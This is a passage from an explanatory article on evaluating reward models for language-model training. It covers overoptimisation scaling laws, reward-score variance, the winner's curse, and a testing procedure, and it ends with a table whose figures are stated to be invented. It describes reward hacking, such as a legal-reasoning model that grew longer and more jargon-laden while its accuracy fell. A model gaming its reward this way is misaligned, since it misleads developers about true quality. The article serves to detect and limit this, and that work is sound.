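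The correlation between the benchmark score and the final result, calculated from the published figures, is 0.72 across all 17 runs and −0.72 without the three sabotaged models. The benchmark can detect a broken reward model, but among the working ones, higher scores tended to go with worse results. The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best of the 17 at best-of-16 sampling, yet reinforcement learning with it improved the language model by only 0.4 points.

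Malik and colleagues attribute this to mismatched lineage. Tulu and Llama 3.1 Instruct descend from the same base model, but their developers trained them further in different ways. A reward model based on one seems to work poorly for training the other. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap. The researchers also found that reward models tend to score responses from their own family more highly than other reward models do, which may partly explain the gap. It is unclear how general the effect is, because the Llama group had only three runs and the experiment trained a single language model. Malik and colleagues advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own language model, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

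### Overoptimisation since 2022

Overoptimisation occurs when a developer optimises so hard for a reward score that true quality falls while the score keeps rising. Measuring it with people takes a very large number of labels, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When they optimised against a smaller model, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

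Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. For best-of-N sampling, that divergence is log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, and the gain in gold score followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage.

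If the errors had been independent and normally distributed, the gold score could not have fallen. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to responses unlike those the reward models had been trained on. Their experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, because they treated the gold model's scores as the truth, including any mistakes.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimisation even in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, so doing without a separate reward model doesn't prevent it. Correcting for response length didn't remove it either.

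More recent work asks how far a developer can safely go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain grows roughly with

√(min(log M, K))

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, optimising harder brings no further gain and risks doing harm. Ten times as much data raises the useful limit on *K* by only 2.3. For best-of-N sampling, that allows about ten times as many candidates. The rule doesn't give a safe number of candidates for a particular dataset, because it contains a constant for how well comparisons carry over between prompts, which a developer would not know.

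Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used real human ratings instead of a gold model. They forecast the gain in human-judged quality as A√K + BK, where K is the KL divergence. The coefficient *A* depends on the average relationship between score and rating, and *B* mainly on whether that relationship holds up towards the extremes. Two reward models with the same overall correlation can therefore produce different gains. Including *B* made the forecasts more accurate on texts they had set aside. But they checked the forecasts only up to a KL divergence of 0.10, while choosing the better of two responses gives 0.19 and choosing the best of 16 gives about 1.8. In a small experiment with actual training, the gain was about half of what the idealised calculation implied.

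Overoptimisation can also begin early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained on an imperfect reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, 141 of the model's answers had gone from right to wrong by the end of training, and only four had gone from wrong to right. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

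### Accuracy on the language model's own responses

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that even a perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor choice for reinforcement learning. The training strengthens responses that earn more reward than the language model's other responses to the same prompt. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the language model is likely to write, the language model learns slowly, even when the ranking is perfect. They proved that as the variance of these scores shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Best-of-N sampling doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the ranking.

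They tested the idea with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model and used a gold reward model in place of people. They trained several reward models on different mixtures of pairs, and built a perfectly accurate one with low variance by shrinking the gaps between the gold model's scores.

| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the language model's own responses | Accuracy on responses from a public dataset |
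|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the language model's own responses | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on the public dataset | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Improvement was much slower with the squeezed model than with less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, an imperfect reward model even worked better than the gold model, though its benefit levelled off sooner. High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment, one public reward model gave the highest variance for every language model and the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best responses.

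The table also shows that an ordinary test can be misleading. The second reward model beats the first by 13 points on the public dataset but loses by seven on the responses it would have to judge during training. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the difference between a reward model's accuracy on its training distribution and its accuracy on the optimised language model's outputs the "reward-model generalization gap". This gap can widen during training because the language model's responses keep changing.

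### A winner's curse that survives sample splitting

Splitting the data is the standard remedy for double dipping. It works for choosing a checkpoint because the part used for measurement contains the same kind of pairs that the claim is about. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that splitting can fail when optimisation moves into regions where data are scarce. They studied rules for assigning treatments to people, but the problem has the same structure for language models.

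In one of their examples, a researcher wants to find the best dose of a treatment between 0 and 1. With one choice of numbers, the true benefit rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the dose goes up to 0.98, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. The researcher has unlimited data from random doses and fits a straight line. The line ranks 98% of random pairs of doses correctly, and its typical error is only 0.08. But it predicts that the best dose is 1, with a benefit of 0.99, when the true benefit at that dose is 0.

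Splitting the data doesn't reveal the mistake. A second line fitted to the other half would be identical and confirm the 0.99. The error comes from the shape of the model, not from noise in one sample, so fresh data of the same kind reproduce it. Bastani and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the model is flexible enough to fit the truth. Regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting noise, can push its estimates for rare cases in the same wrong direction in every sample.

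They also simulated a system that assigns refugees to 43 American locations to improve their chances of finding work. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could raise employment, yet a standard evaluation method estimated gains of around 60%. The simulation reused the same model or retrained it on resampled data, so the claim about full sample splitting rests on the theory. The simulation also doesn't show that real refugee matching fails. But 53 of the 55 relevant papers they found in *Management Science* used the faulty method, relying on a model's predictions to evaluate its own or a similar model's decisions.

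A developer of reward models could make the same mistake in two ways. The first is to rely on held-out accuracy, which describes ordinary pairs and, however carefully measured, is weak evidence about the unusual responses that optimisation finds. The second is to train another reward model on the other half of the data and use it to judge the selected responses, which is no better if both models have learned to favour confident answers. The reliable evidence is what people think of the selected responses, just as in the refugee problem it is whether people found work.

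### A procedure for testing under optimisation

1. Fix the use: the language model, the prompts, the method and the range of strengths, such as 4 to 256 candidates. A result for one method doesn't cover another. In a small worked example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), best-of-N sampling drove true reward down to about 0.10, while a more limited method using the same scores ended at 0.60.
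2. On new prompts, generate responses at several strengths. Ask people to compare each one with a random response from the unoptimised model, without telling them which is which. Use annotators who contributed nothing to the training data.
3. Track the gap between the reward score and human judgment. To put them on the same scale, convert the score differences into predicted preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula. A widening gap is normal, but people's preference for the selected responses should not fall.
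4. Collect extra labels for the responses with the highest scores. With 16 candidates, the winner comes from the top tenth of scores 81% of the time, so labels spread evenly over all scores are mostly in the wrong place. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes using the relationship between score rank and true quality in an audit set to decide how many candidates are safe.
5. Look for errors deliberately. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained language models to write pairs of responses on which several preference models disagreed. In small experiments with a simulated judge, this turned up more pairs that the preference models got wrong. People can then label those pairs. The method misses any error that all the preference models share.
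6. Choose the strength on one set of human labels and report the result on another, since picking the best of several strengths brings back the ordinary winner's curse.
7. Repeat the test whenever the language model changes, including during reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues found that the best of four public reward models depended on which language model they were training. Retraining the reward model on fresh human labels along the way should also reduce overoptimisation, though by the calculations of Gao and colleagues it doesn't remove the part caused by ordinary noise.

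### The 78% example under optimisation

Suppose the developer plans to use the reward model for best-of-N sampling and tests it on 400 new prompts at each strength, with one human comparison per prompt (all figures are invented).

| Candidates | Predicted preference for the selected response | People's actual preference | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72% | 66% | 6 |
| 16 | 82% | 70% | 12 |
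| 64 | 88% | 69% | 19 |
| 256 | 92% | 63% | 29 |

The margin of error on each human figure is about ±4.5 points if the comparisons are independent, so the test can't distinguish 16 candidates from 64 and gives no reason to generate the extra 48. The fall at 256 is a sign that the search has started to pick responses the reward model overrates. The developer would do best to use 16 candidates, collect another 400 comparisons at that setting, and publish the new result alongside the 78%.
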